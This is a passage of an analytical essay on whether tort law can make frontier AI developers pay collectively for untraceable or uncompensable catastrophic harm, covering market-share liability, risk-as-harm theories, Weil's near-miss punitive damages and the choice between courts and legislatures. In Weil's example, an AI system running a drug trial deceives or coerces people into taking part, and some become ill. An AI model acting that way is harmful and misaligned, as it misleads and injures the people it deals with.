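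Geistfeld's reasoning also matters when a firm cannot pay. If the largest firm were bankrupt, joint and several liability would make the other two cover its $50 billion. But Geistfeld defends joint liability by arguing that no defendant ends up paying more than its share, which would no longer be true. His argument therefore seems to favour several liability in that case, which would leave the victims $50 billion short.

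The source of the uncertainty also limits when claimants can group suspects together. Geistfeld thinks claimants must name the smallest group of suspects they can reasonably identify. DES claimants could sue everyone in the market because the makers had sold the same drug in a way that made it impractical to tell the makers apart. People with asbestos diseases must show which makers' products they were exposed to, because those products differed and the evidence was lost only through the passage of time. Victims of an attack would be more like the DES claimants if developers had released models in a form that left no logs. Grouping would be harder to justify if the police had lost the attacker's computer, because the victims would then be more like the asbestos claimants.

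### Whether every developer acted wrongly

The DES companies were all accused of the same failure, so evidence of what was known about the drug's dangers could count against all of them. AI developers differ in how they test, safeguard and release their models, so a court could find one careless and another careful. Geistfeld's rule covers only developers that would be liable if they had caused the harm.

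In the example of the $100 billion catastrophe, suppose the firm with 20 per cent took reasonable care. There is an 80 per cent chance that one of the two careless firms was responsible, so the victims recover $80 billion. But if the careful firm was the one with 50 per cent, the chance that one of the careless firms was responsible is exactly 50 per cent, which is not enough, and the victims recover nothing. This approach is still more generous than Weinrib's, under which the victims would lose if any possible culprit might be innocent. However, two careless firms could escape paying because a third, larger firm behaved well.

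Strict liability would remove this difficulty, since every developer would be liable if its model had caused the harm. The victims could then group all three developers. But a firm that had neither acted carelessly nor injured anyone might have to pay, which is much harder to defend as corrective justice than holding two careless hunters liable.

### Whether the products were alike

Courts usually require products to be fungible before they will use market shares. Rostron distinguishes three meanings of "fungible": the products do the same job, people cannot tell them apart, or they are equally dangerous. The first two may explain why a victim cannot identify the maker, but only the third makes a company's market share a good measure of the chance that it injured her.

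Some AI models are more dangerous than others because they help attackers much more readily. Geistfeld discusses a similar problem using a well-known example in which a bus injures somebody on a road where one company owns 51 per cent of the buses. If that company trains its drivers better than its competitor does, it may be responsible for much less than 51 per cent of the careless driving.

Factor VIII, a blood-clotting protein given to people with haemophilia, is a closer parallel to AI than DES is. In the 1980s, HIV contaminated many companies' products, and patients often could not tell whose had infected them. *Accounting for Risk Disparity* (2006) points out that DES was uniformly toxic, whereas the danger of Factor VIII depended on how carefully each company produced it. Charging by sales alone would therefore treat a careful producer like a careless one. The paper proposes releasing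 companies that can disprove causation, dividing the loss among the rest by relative culpability, and giving discounts to those that effectively reduced the danger.

A discount fits evidential grouping if it reflects a smaller chance of having caused the injury. But the proposal also aims to compensate victims in full. If the other companies had to cover the discounted amount, they could pay more than their shares of the risk.

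Rostron suggests several other ways to measure risk when products differ. A court could adjust market shares using test results for vaccines, or experts' assessments of asbestos brake pads. For guns, it could look at the injuries that investigators had traced to particular manufacturers and divide the untraced injuries in the same proportions. (Rostron had represented claimants in some of the gun cases, and he acknowledges that judges resisted the idea.)

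Using traced incidents to divide liability for untraced ones would be risky for AI, because some developers' models may be easier to trace than others. Suppose one developer offers its model only through an API and another publishes its weights, and each model contributes to 50 attacks. Investigators trace 45 of the first developer's attacks and 10 of the second's, so the first accounts for 82 per cent of the traced attacks. A court that used this figure would charge the first developer for about 37 of the 45 untraced attacks, although its model contributed to only five of them.

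Geistfeld thinks courts should not require the defendants' products to be fungible. Someone might, for example, have contracted HIV either from a sexual partner who concealed the infection or from one of several suppliers of contaminated blood. These defendants behaved differently, but each may have caused the infection. Geistfeld would divide liability by the risk each created, and suggests calling this "risk-adjusted" liability.

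He answers the worry about measurement by treating each defendant's share as a question about damages, for which courts accept rougher evidence. If a careless driver permanently disables a law student, nobody can prove what she would have earned in 30 years' time, but the court still estimates it. The driver created that uncertainty, so it should not defeat her claim.

The comparison works only when all the possible culprits are in court. If some are missing, the claimant must show that the one that injured her is more likely than not among those present, which requires estimating everyone's share of the risk. Whether anyone is liable, and how much each pays, then depends on that estimate. There are fewer frontier AI developers than there were DES makers, which should make it easier to bring them all to court. But an attacker might have used a foreign developer's model or an anonymous modification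 of an open one.

### When courts relax proof against a single defendant

Courts also make causation easier to prove when there is only one possible defendant. The question is then usually whether the defendant's carelessness made a difference. Suppose a developer skips a safety test, and a user is later injured by following its chatbot's dangerous advice. The user knows whose model it was, but must still show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the developer to add a safeguard. Weil argues that this will often be too hard to show because AI models are opaque, and that developers should therefore face strict liability.

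Ramakrishnan replies that judges have dealt with similar problems. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the injured person can rarely prove that she would have followed a warning, so some courts presume that she would have. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi wrote more generally that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury or judge may find that the negligence caused it.

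Strong evidence of carelessness can help a claimant whose evidence of causation is weak. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a crew member fell overboard, and his shipmates discovered he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain chose not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the man, but an appeal court still required full damages. Ramakrishnan explains that juries usually decide carelessness and causation together, so a judge who sees clear evidence of carelessness can let a case proceed on weaker evidence of causation.

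He expects this to matter when an attacker might have succeeded without an AI model, or when a child who was already mentally ill dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. He also speculates that judges might be stricter about causation if they no longer had to consider whether the developer had been negligent.

This leniency has limits. In lawsuits accusing gun makers of careless marketing, any negligence seemed to have increased the danger to the public only slightly. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *Concern for Cause*, agreed with two other scholars that ordinary factual causation was therefore as central to these cases as the larger policy questions. The same problem would arise if a developer's model gave an attacker little he could not have found elsewhere.

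Calabresi's rule would also be awkward to apply to an untraceable attack. Evidence that a developer skipped its safety tests may suggest that the tests would have prevented an attack with its model, but it does not show that the attackers used that model rather than a competitor's. If all five developers had been careless, the rule might seem to justify a separate finding against each, although the attackers used only one model. The victims would still need something like evidential grouping and a way to divide the loss.

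All these rules fill a gap in the evidence, and a developer can defeat them by proving that its model was not involved. Under charge 2, which makes developers cover a bankrupt rival's debt, there is no gap because the court has already found whose model caused the catastrophe. Even clear proof that another developer was careless could not support an inference that it did the harm. Geistfeld's rule does not support the charge either, because the other developers are not in the group that may have caused the injury. Their defense also would not let everyone escape liability, since the responsible firm remains liable even if it cannot pay.

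## Whether imposing a risk is itself a wrong that must be paid for

Evidential grouping and the other rules of proof help an injured person show who caused the injury. They cannot justify charge 3, damages for unrealised risk, because nobody has been injured. If the developer owes anything, it is for creating the danger. Some legal theorists think people do owe something for danger alone, and one of them, Christopher Schroeder, bases this conclusion on corrective justice itself.

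### Careless people who hurt nobody

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagines two drivers, Fate and Fortune, in "Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss" (1995). Each looks away from the road for a moment to read about a sale in a shop window. Fortune hits no one, but Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life and sues for $5 million. Tort law makes Fate pay for the injury and Fortune pay nothing, although both men did the same thing.

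Geistfeld reports Waldron's conclusion that this "liability lottery" can be fair, but no fairer than a scheme that charges people for the risks they create. If one in 10,000 distracted drivers caused a $5 million injury, charging each driver $500 would raise the same amount. Waldron's argument leaves a legislature free to choose either scheme, but it does not show that Fortune, the distracted driver who injured no one, owes anything under the present one.

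Schroeder (1990) goes further in *Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks*, arguing that corrective justice makes people liable for increasing the risk of harm to others, whether or not the harm occurs. The usual reason for such a view is that a driver decides how carefully to drive but not whether a motorcyclist is in front of him. If liability responds to what people do, it should treat Fate and Fortune, the two equally careless drivers, alike even though only one of them hit someone.

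Schroeder's position, that increasing someone's risk is enough to complete the wrong, is closer to Weinrib's than Calabresi's is. The person who creates the danger is a doer and each person exposed to it is a sufferer, so a payment from one to the other still links two people. But Weinrib thinks the wrong is complete only when the danger turns into an injury.

However, if bad luck should not increase what a careless person owes, then Fate also owes only $500. The motorcyclist recovers his $5 million only if someone collects $500 from each of the 10,000 careless drivers and gives it to him. Nearly all of that money would come from drivers who never endangered him and who, on Schroeder's view, owe it to the people they did endanger. The argument from luck therefore supports a common fund better than it supports lawsuits between two people.

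### Risk alone, and risk once somebody is injured

Geistfeld identifies two practical problems with charging for risk alone. The first is the number of claims. If a product carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of injury, the ordinary rule, which requires an injury, produces about 1 claim for every 10,000 people exposed. Without that requirement, there could be 10,000 claims. The second problem is that everyone exposed to the same risk would receive the same damages, including the person who was injured. If the injury costs $1 million, each of the 10,000 would receive $100. The maker pays $1 million under either rule, but only the ordinary rule gives the money to the injured person, who needs it.

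Charging for risk only after an injury avoids both problems. A claimant must then show that the defendant exposed her to a danger and that she suffered the type of harm it threatened. Richard Wright interpreted *Sindell* this way in "Causation in Tort Law" (1985), writing that the court had in effect begun to treat "tortious exposure to a risk" as itself an injury, provided that the risk might have led to the claimant's illness. On this reading, a company with 10 per cent of the DES market pays in full for a smaller wrong that it did commit, rather than paying a tenth of the damages for a tumour that it probably did not cause. The House of Lords took this approach in *Barker v. Corus* (2006), a British asbestos case.

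Geistfeld objects that market-share liability would hardly be controversial if courts understood the claim as Wright does. This is a good reason to doubt Wright's account of what courts believe they are doing, but it does not show that they would be wrong to adopt his view.

A more serious difficulty is that the injury requirement has only a practical justification here. If exposure is the wrong, the 9,999 people who stayed well suffered the same wrong as the one who fell ill, yet they receive nothing. But if she alone has a claim because she fell ill, exposure was not the whole wrong. Wright's interpretation could still help the residents of a city after an untraceable attack (charge 1), because they were injured, but it does not support charge 3, under which nobody has been injured.

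### Whether being put at risk is a harm

Tort law ordinarily compensates only people who have suffered harm, which is an obstacle to Charge 3. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) collects statements of this rule, including one by the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein. In *Is risk a harm?*, Finkelstein (2003) nevertheless argues that exposure to risk can satisfy the rule because it is itself a form of harm, alongside outcomes such as physical injury. Her examples are a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing, a doctor who operates after drinking, and an exhausted pilot with a full plane, all in cases where nothing goes wrong.

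Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher (he did not co-write *Negligence Without Harm*), disagrees. An essay in *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013) explains his argument. If the physical facts already determine which of the people exposed to a chemical will become ill, someone who knew all those facts could divide the people, at the moment of exposure, into those the chemical will injure and those it will not. The exposure does not affect the health of the second group. Their "risk" existed only because nobody knew which group they were in. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if outcomes such as illness are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute.

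In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues, much as Perry does, that imposing a frequentist risk should not lead to tort liability, at least if liability requires harm. Frequentist risk is roughly how often people in a given position come to harm. Such frequencies are especially hard to use for AI, because there is no long series of similar model releases from which to calculate how often one ends in an epidemic.

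Finkelstein's view is most plausible while the danger has not yet passed. Someone facing a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million would have to pay about $100 to insure against it, so the risk worsens her prospects by about that much. Once the danger has passed, she is exactly as well off as she would have been without it. Under charge 3, the developer has withdrawn the model before anyone sues, and most of the people it endangered may never have known they were at risk, so it is hard to say what loss a payment would repair.

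The developer may still have done something wrong. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam. He never notices her.

Rowe notes that Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, and treats whether she also harms him as a further question. If a person can wrong someone without harming him, the right response may be to stop, apologise or accept punishment rather than pay compensation.

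Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, defend the ordinary rule by looking at what negligence law requires. Criminal law punishes inchoate crimes such as attempts, but they argue that there are no inchoate torts. On their account, negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure others, rather than a duty to avoid creating risks. A driver who speeds past the children and hits nobody has therefore not committed this wrong against them. They add that theories of deterrence struggle to explain why tort law requires an injury, whereas the requirement makes sense if tort law exists to give victims of a wrong recourse against whoever committed it. This is a persuasive account of existing negligence law, but it does not show that a legislature would be mistaken to create a duty not to endanger people.

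Courts already disagree about a related question, whether people exposed to a toxic substance can recover the cost of regular medical tests they may need for years, even if they never become ill. In *Wood v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2002), Kentucky's highest court refused to make a drug company pay for such tests, and Schwartz and Appel (2024) quote its rule that "With no injury there can be no cause of action". Geistfeld (2024) replies that the states that do allow these claims have not been overwhelmed by lawsuits. He thinks the difficult question is whether, as a matter of principle, people without a bodily injury should recover this financial cost.

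The claimant in a monitoring case has at least suffered a loss, because she has to pay for the monitoring. Suppose a city spends $5 million testing its sewage for new viruses after a developer carelessly releases a dangerous model. Making the developer reimburse the city would repair an actual loss, so it is easier to defend than making the developer pay everyone who was briefly in danger. But the developer would owe only what the city spent, which could be far less than the expected cost of an epidemic.

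### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil's plan for punitive damages after a near miss avoids the dispute over whether risk is harm, because it applies only after somebody has suffered an ordinary injury. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using these damages to "pull forward" the liability that a developer could never pay after a catastrophe. He was still presenting the plan in February 2026. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* lists it alongside strict liability and a requirement to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

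His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it would behave, and they could not have been confident that its misbehaviour would stop at a drug trial. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for what each patient would receive on top of compensation:

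S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the patient's punitive damages.
- N is the expected cost of the catastrophes that the developer risked and could never have paid for.
- CP is the patient's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss for which people could realistically recover compensation.
- EP measures how far precautions against this patient's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the expected injury would also halve that risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
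- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable injuries.

Suppose the system had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $600 billion catastrophe, so N is $600 million. Suppose it also injured some patients by deceiving them and others through ordinary dosing errors, and that these injuries cost $30 million in total.

| | Deceived patients | Patients given the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
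| Total losses | $10 million | $20 million |
| Fall in catastrophic risk from halving these injuries | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |
| EP | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| EP / EA, where EA is 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Punitive damages for a patient who lost $1 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Punitive damages for the whole group | $400 million | $200 million |

The two groups together receive exactly N. A developer that prevented half the dosing errors without making a catastrophe less likely would pay less compensation but still owe about $600 million in punitive damages. It could avoid the punitive damages by eliminating every small injury while leaving the larger danger in place, which worries Weil. He also accepts, in *The limits of liability* (2024), that the plan does not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to come with any warning.

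A jury would have to estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system. Weil hopes that tests of the model's capabilities and behaviour would help. Even very small probabilities can produce enormous sums. In the AXRP interview, the host mentions that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. Weil says in the interview that the most liability insurance now available is around $10 billion, so a developer might be unable to pay even for the near miss. Tort judgments usually put a lower value on a life, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

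*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sets Weil's plan against proposals to limit or bar punitive damages, which would make AI liability easier to insure.

Weil responds to corrective-justice theorists largely by rejecting their account of what tort law is for. He told AXRP that he prefers to judge the law by its economic effects, and that the best reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone would not deter people enough. He acknowledged that this is not the dominant view. Others think punitive damages express society's disapproval, so it "doesn't sit right" with them to punish a developer beyond the harm it did when it was merely negligent or not negligent at all.

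Weil draws on the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. If only one victim in four sues, for example, the defendant should pay four times that victim's loss. But the other three victims have also suffered losses. Weil would charge developers for losses that could have happened but didn't, which is harder to justify to anyone who thinks damages should repair a loss.

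His paper also suggests that a legislature could divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. This would partly answer the complaint that the injured patient has no special right to the money. It would also make the payment look more like a fine.

### *Philip Morris v. Williams*

American constitutional law is a further obstacle. Jesse Williams, a heavy smoker, died of lung cancer, and his widow sued Philip Morris for deceiving him about the danger. Her lawyer asked the Oregon jury to think about the other smokers in the state who had died, and the jury awarded her $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit.

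The majority reasoned that a company cannot defend itself against absent victims, for example by showing that a particular smoker knew the danger. A jury would also have to guess how many victims there were and how badly the company had hurt them. Jurors may consider the danger to other people when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was, but they may not add damages to punish the company for injuring those people.

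Weil's formula seems to do something very similar, since nearly all of N represents harm to people who are not in court. A supporter could reply that *Williams* concerned people the company had actually injured, whereas a near miss leaves no absent victims whose separate circumstances need investigating. The developer could also call its own experts to dispute N. These points weaken the court's first reason but not its second, because estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe involves even more guesswork than counting smokers who had died.

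The majority also said that when courts considered potential harm in earlier cases, they meant potential harm to the claimant. That limit would leave almost nothing to recover under Weil's plan. If a patient's life is worth $10 million, her expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction is about $10.

Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. In the drug trial example, the deceived patients receive 40 times their compensation. According to the Cato Institute's *Philip Morris v. Williams*, Polinsky and Shavell argued in a brief they co-wrote for the case that large and small companies generally have enough incentive to take care when damages equal the harm they cause. Weil could accept this but reply that damages cannot equal the harm when a catastrophe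 would bankrupt the developer.

Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make the changes he wants, and puts more hope in statutes. He told AXRP that a statute might address much of the constitutional concern by giving developers notice of what they could owe. But notice was only part of the problem in *Williams*, so a statute would help more if it also specified how to calculate N, or if it replaced the punitive damages with a penalty payable to the state.

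The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm avoids these difficulties because it imposes no charge for a near miss.

### Paying for one's own risk and paying for a rival's

Whatever their other weaknesses, under these arguments for charge 3 a developer pays for a danger that its own model created, whereas under charge 2 it pays for harm done by a rival's model. Weil rejects even a milder version of charge 2. *The limits of liability* imagines a developer that publishes information about its model, which helps slower firms catch up and makes the leading firms less careful. Weil thinks holding the first developer liable for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

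One could still defend charge 2 as an indirect way of making each developer pay for its own risk. Suppose five developers each have $30 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance this year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe, so each creates an expected loss of $50 million. If one of them causes the catastrophe, it pays $30 billion and the other four pay $5 billion each. Each developer's expected payments are then $30 million for its own catastrophe and $20 million for its rivals', which together equal the expected loss it creates. This arrangement resembles Waldron's lottery, with smaller stakes and more losers.

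The result depends on the five being equally dangerous. Suppose one of them is reckless and has a six-in-1,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and assume that the law measures risk perfectly and divides any unpaid damages in proportion to it. The reckless developer creates an expected loss of $300 million but expects to pay only about $233 million. Each careful developer creates an expected loss of $50 million but expects to pay about $67 million. The careful developers pay too much because the reckless one is the most likely to fail, and a failed developer cannot contribute to its own unpaid damages.

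The timing of the payments is also hard to explain if developers owe money for the danger they created. A developer should then owe the same amount whether or not a rival has a disaster. Under Friedman's proposal, it could owe $5 billion or nothing for the same conduct, depending on whether another firm caused a catastrophe and how much money that firm had. Someone who objects to Fate's bad luck in hitting the motorcyclist should also object to a charge that depends on another firm's luck.

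Developers could avoid both problems by paying in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests an industry mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that the frontier AI companies would own and use to insure one another against catastrophes. If each company's premium matched its own risk, the reckless developer in the example would pay $300 million a year and each of the others $50 million. A company's premiums might compensate the victims of a rival's model, but no company would have paid for more risk than it created. This would require measuring each developer's risk better than Friedman's formula does.

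Even an accurate premium would charge a developer for the danger that remained after it had taken every reasonable precaution. Finkelstein's speeding driver, drunk doctor and exhausted pilot all endanger people wrongfully, so a careful developer could say that her argument does not apply to it. Supporters would need a separate reason to charge for the remaining danger. They could use the rationale for strict liability for blasting with dynamite, which is that people who choose an unusually dangerous activity should bear its costs even when they are careful.

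## Whether courts or legislatures should impose the charge

Judges created market-share liability, but Friedman's shared residual liability and a levy on computing power would need a statute. Gifford and some other critics object less to charging an industry than to letting judges do it. If they are right, people could reasonably accept a charge in a statute that they would reject in a court judgment.

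### The case for legislatures

A court can bind only the companies that somebody sues, and different courts may treat the same product differently. *Accounting for Risk Disparity* describes this happening with contaminated Factor VIII, a blood-clotting protein. Hawaii's highest court followed New York's strict DES rule and released only companies that had no product on the market at the time of the injury. A federal court in Florida let claimants rely on market shares if they had genuinely tried to identify the supplier. Congress could set one rule for every developer doing business in the United States, including developers that no victim would think of suing. Legal writers were asking for legislation in 1982, two years after *Sindell*, when Cynthia Chase published "A Plea for Legislative Alternatives" to market-share liability.

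A statute can also take effect before a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer, worth less than $1 trillion, that can release a model in one of two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. If the more dangerous release is also more profitable, strict liability gives the developer no financial reason to avoid it, because either disaster would bankrupt the company. Negligence law gives the developer some reason to choose the safer release, because it might then persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. A legislature could forbid the more dangerous release, or charge more for it in advance.

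A levy can raise money before a disaster and help to prevent one, whereas courts award damages after the harm, to the people who sued. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion a year on computing power for training. A 1 per cent levy would raise $500 million a year, which could pay for testing models, monitoring sewage for new viruses and stockpiling protective equipment.

Legislators can hold hearings, order tests of every developer's models, publish a rate and change it the following year. A judge has only the evidence the two sides bring, and the jury disbands after the verdict. Voters can also remove legislators who set a bad rate. Many American state judges face elections too, but they are supposed to follow the law even when voters dislike the result.

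A legislature may not use these powers well. The policy researcher Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Congress has not properly funded the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, although both parties often support the controls. A levy could pay for its own regulator, but only if legislators let the regulator keep the money. Accountability to voters also may not reliably protect the companies. There are few frontier developers, and a legislator may overcharge them to win votes or undercharge them to attract campaign money.

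### The case for courts

An injured person can sue without waiting for a majority to agree with her. Negligence law already applies to AI developers, so van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think it can fill the gap until legislatures act. They add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in many states than one central agency.

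Lawsuits can also bring out facts that a company would rather keep private. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, alleges that the company rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly before release. A court can order both sides to hand over documents and let each question the other's witnesses. Legislative committees can demand documents too, but they rarely have to rule on one company's conduct on one occasion.

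Courts are used to adapting old rules to new products. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball recounts how judges, juries and legal scholars built the American system of strict product liability in the twentieth century, largely without a legislative vote. He warns AI companies that judges could do the same to them. A supporter of the courts could cite the same history as evidence that the law can keep up with new dangers when legislators do not.

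A legislature can overrule judges who get a rule wrong, as Georgia, Alabama and Wisconsin did with versions of market-share liability, which answers the complaint that judges have the last word. But a statute is harder to pass than to block, so who acts first matters a great deal, and leaving the decision to legislatures is not neutral between the companies and the victims. If a court imposes a charge, the companies have to organise to remove it, and they have the money to do so. If courts leave the matter to the legislature, the people who would benefit from a charge have to organise to get one passed, and most future victims of an AI catastrophe do not know that they will be victims.

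Courts, however, are a slow and expensive way to transfer money from developers to victims. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle, which leaves later courts with few decisions to follow. Ball reports that victims receive roughly half of what tort defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. If courts imposed a collective charge, victims might receive an even smaller portion, because every developer would have a reason to hire experts to dispute its share.

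### Rules that arrive after the conduct

A developer can buy insurance, raise its prices or cancel a release only if it knows what it might owe. A rule that a court invents in a later lawsuit comes too late for any of these steps. The DES makers had stopped selling the drug for use in pregnancy years before *Sindell*, so the new rule could not make them more careful with it. Uncertainty about liability can also harm companies that never face a claim. Ball blames the expansion of tort liability for a crisis in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers struggled to buy any insurance.

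The best defense of the courts is that the companies already had a duty to take care. *Sindell* changed only what happened when a victim could not identify the maker, and no company deserves protection for a plan that relied on victims being unable to identify it. This defense works for charge 1, a share of an untraceable harm, if every developer that pays was careless, but it fails for charge 2, under which developers cover a bankrupt rival's debt. A careful developer would have had no reason to expect that bill, so it would not have known to try to reduce it by watching its rivals.

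A court can avoid surprising companies by applying a new rule only to later conduct, but then the claimant who persuaded it to adopt the rule may get nothing. Legislatures can surprise companies too, as New York's did when it revived expired DES claims decades after some of the sales. But a legislature loses nothing by giving notice first, whereas a court normally decides what somebody owes for something that has already happened.

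The choice between courts and legislatures matters most to those who want liability to make AI safer. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, writes that the liability a company expects, rather than the eventual award, shapes its decisions. He therefore wants legislatures to announce the rules early, and warns readers not to take his case for liability as "an argument for judge-made law".

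### How writers on AI divide the work

Weil was replying to van der Merwe and his co-authors, who give lawsuits a supporting role and would choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. Two of their reasons are that a company cannot pay more than it owns and that companies misjudge their own models. If five developers have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger may be the most eager to release, and the threat of damages will not restrain a company that expects nothing to go wrong. A rule that binds every developer would restrain that company whatever it believed. A levy would also apply to it, because it would have to pay before anyone found out who was right about the danger.

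Weil thinks developers will take too little care as long as other people bear the risk, and that liability deals with this directly. He rejects a tax on AI risk by comparing AI with climate change. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because the damage from an extra tonne is relatively easy to estimate, while a particular flood is hard to trace to a particular power station. He expects that with AI, the danger added by one decision in a laboratory will be hard to estimate, but investigators will often be able to trace a harm to a system and its developer.

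Weil's objection does not apply to a levy that only raises money for prevention, because it does not have to measure each developer's risk. Liability, which he prefers, does not help when investigators cannot trace the harm, and that is the only situation where charge 1 is needed.

Weil also argues that regulators, like juries, must estimate the danger, but must do so earlier, before they can see how the system fails. He adds that strict liability rewards a developer for finding new safety measures, whereas a regulator can usually require only known ones. Both points favour charging the developer that did the harm, because a rival that pays a share of the damages has learned nothing about its own model from the failure.

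Ramakrishnan has moved further towards regulation since 2024. In September of that year, he suggested in a newspaper piece headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI" that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he writes that they are now emerging and that robust regulation is urgent.

Ramakrishnan still wants courts to develop negligence law. If a model behaves in a plainly faulty way, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer that the developer was careless without further proof. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries, such as losses to a customer whom an AI sales agent defrauds. Weil says courts can find a developer negligent for omitting a precaution, but not for deciding to build or release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan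 disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If he is right, courts already have a way to deal with the most reckless releases.

His main worry is that liability could discourage developers from researching the dangers of their models, even though society depends on them to discover what those models can do. A developer that tests its model and finds a serious risk has created evidence that a claimant could use to prove causation, or to win punitive damages by showing that the developer knew of the risk. He also worries that a developer that has already caused a ruinous harm might gamble on another risky release while it waits for the verdict, because it has little left to lose and a big success might save it.

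Ramakrishnan does not apply the first worry to collective charges, but it affects some of them more than others. If a court divided an untraceable loss among developers according to risk, a developer whose tests showed that its model could help design a virus would have produced the evidence for increasing its own share. A levy based on a crude measure such as computing power would stay the same whatever the tests found, so it would not discourage testing, though it would not reward safety either.

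He suggests several reforms that he thinks only legislatures could properly make. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and report it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable if they had not used such investigators. The developer could also owe a penalty for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. The penalty would depend on what rivals did, but rivals would not have to pay it. He doubts these reforms would be enough without rules that apply before harm occurs.

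Ball would rather reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits. His 2025 paper proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a high safety standard. Certification would protect a developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. California legislators considered a similar arrangement in SB 813, a 2025 bill whose early versions would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage.

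Certification would have the opposite effect from charges 1 and 2. If attackers used a certified model to shut down a city's water supply, the residents might be unable to recover damages even from the model's developer. Certification might make such an attack less likely, but a legislature that adopted it would need another source of money for the victims. Ball has also sketched a system of contracts between developers and their business customers, which he says would probably not cover catastrophes. For those, he mentions collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, as a possible long-term solution.

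These writers all discuss catastrophic risk but seldom discuss making one developer pay for another's harm. Weil would charge each developer for the danger it created. Van der Merwe and his co-authors, and Ramakrishnan in his later article, would deal with the largest dangers mainly through regulation. Ramakrishnan's proposals for negligence law concern claims against the developer of the harmful model. Ball comes closest to a shared charge when he mentions collective insurance, but he does not say who would owe what. Their disagreement over lawsuits and regulation is therefore less relevant to charges 1 and 2 than it might seem. Someone could agree with Weil that liability should be the main tool and still think that a careful rival should pay nothing.

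### What the law says now

American legislatures have begun to pass AI liability laws, but none of the main ones makes a developer pay for harm done by a competitor's model or pay into a fund for future victims. Ramakrishnan lists one California law that stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York also require frontier developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents.

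The federal proposals mostly rely on duties, fines and ordinary lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that developers would face penalties for their own disobedience of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

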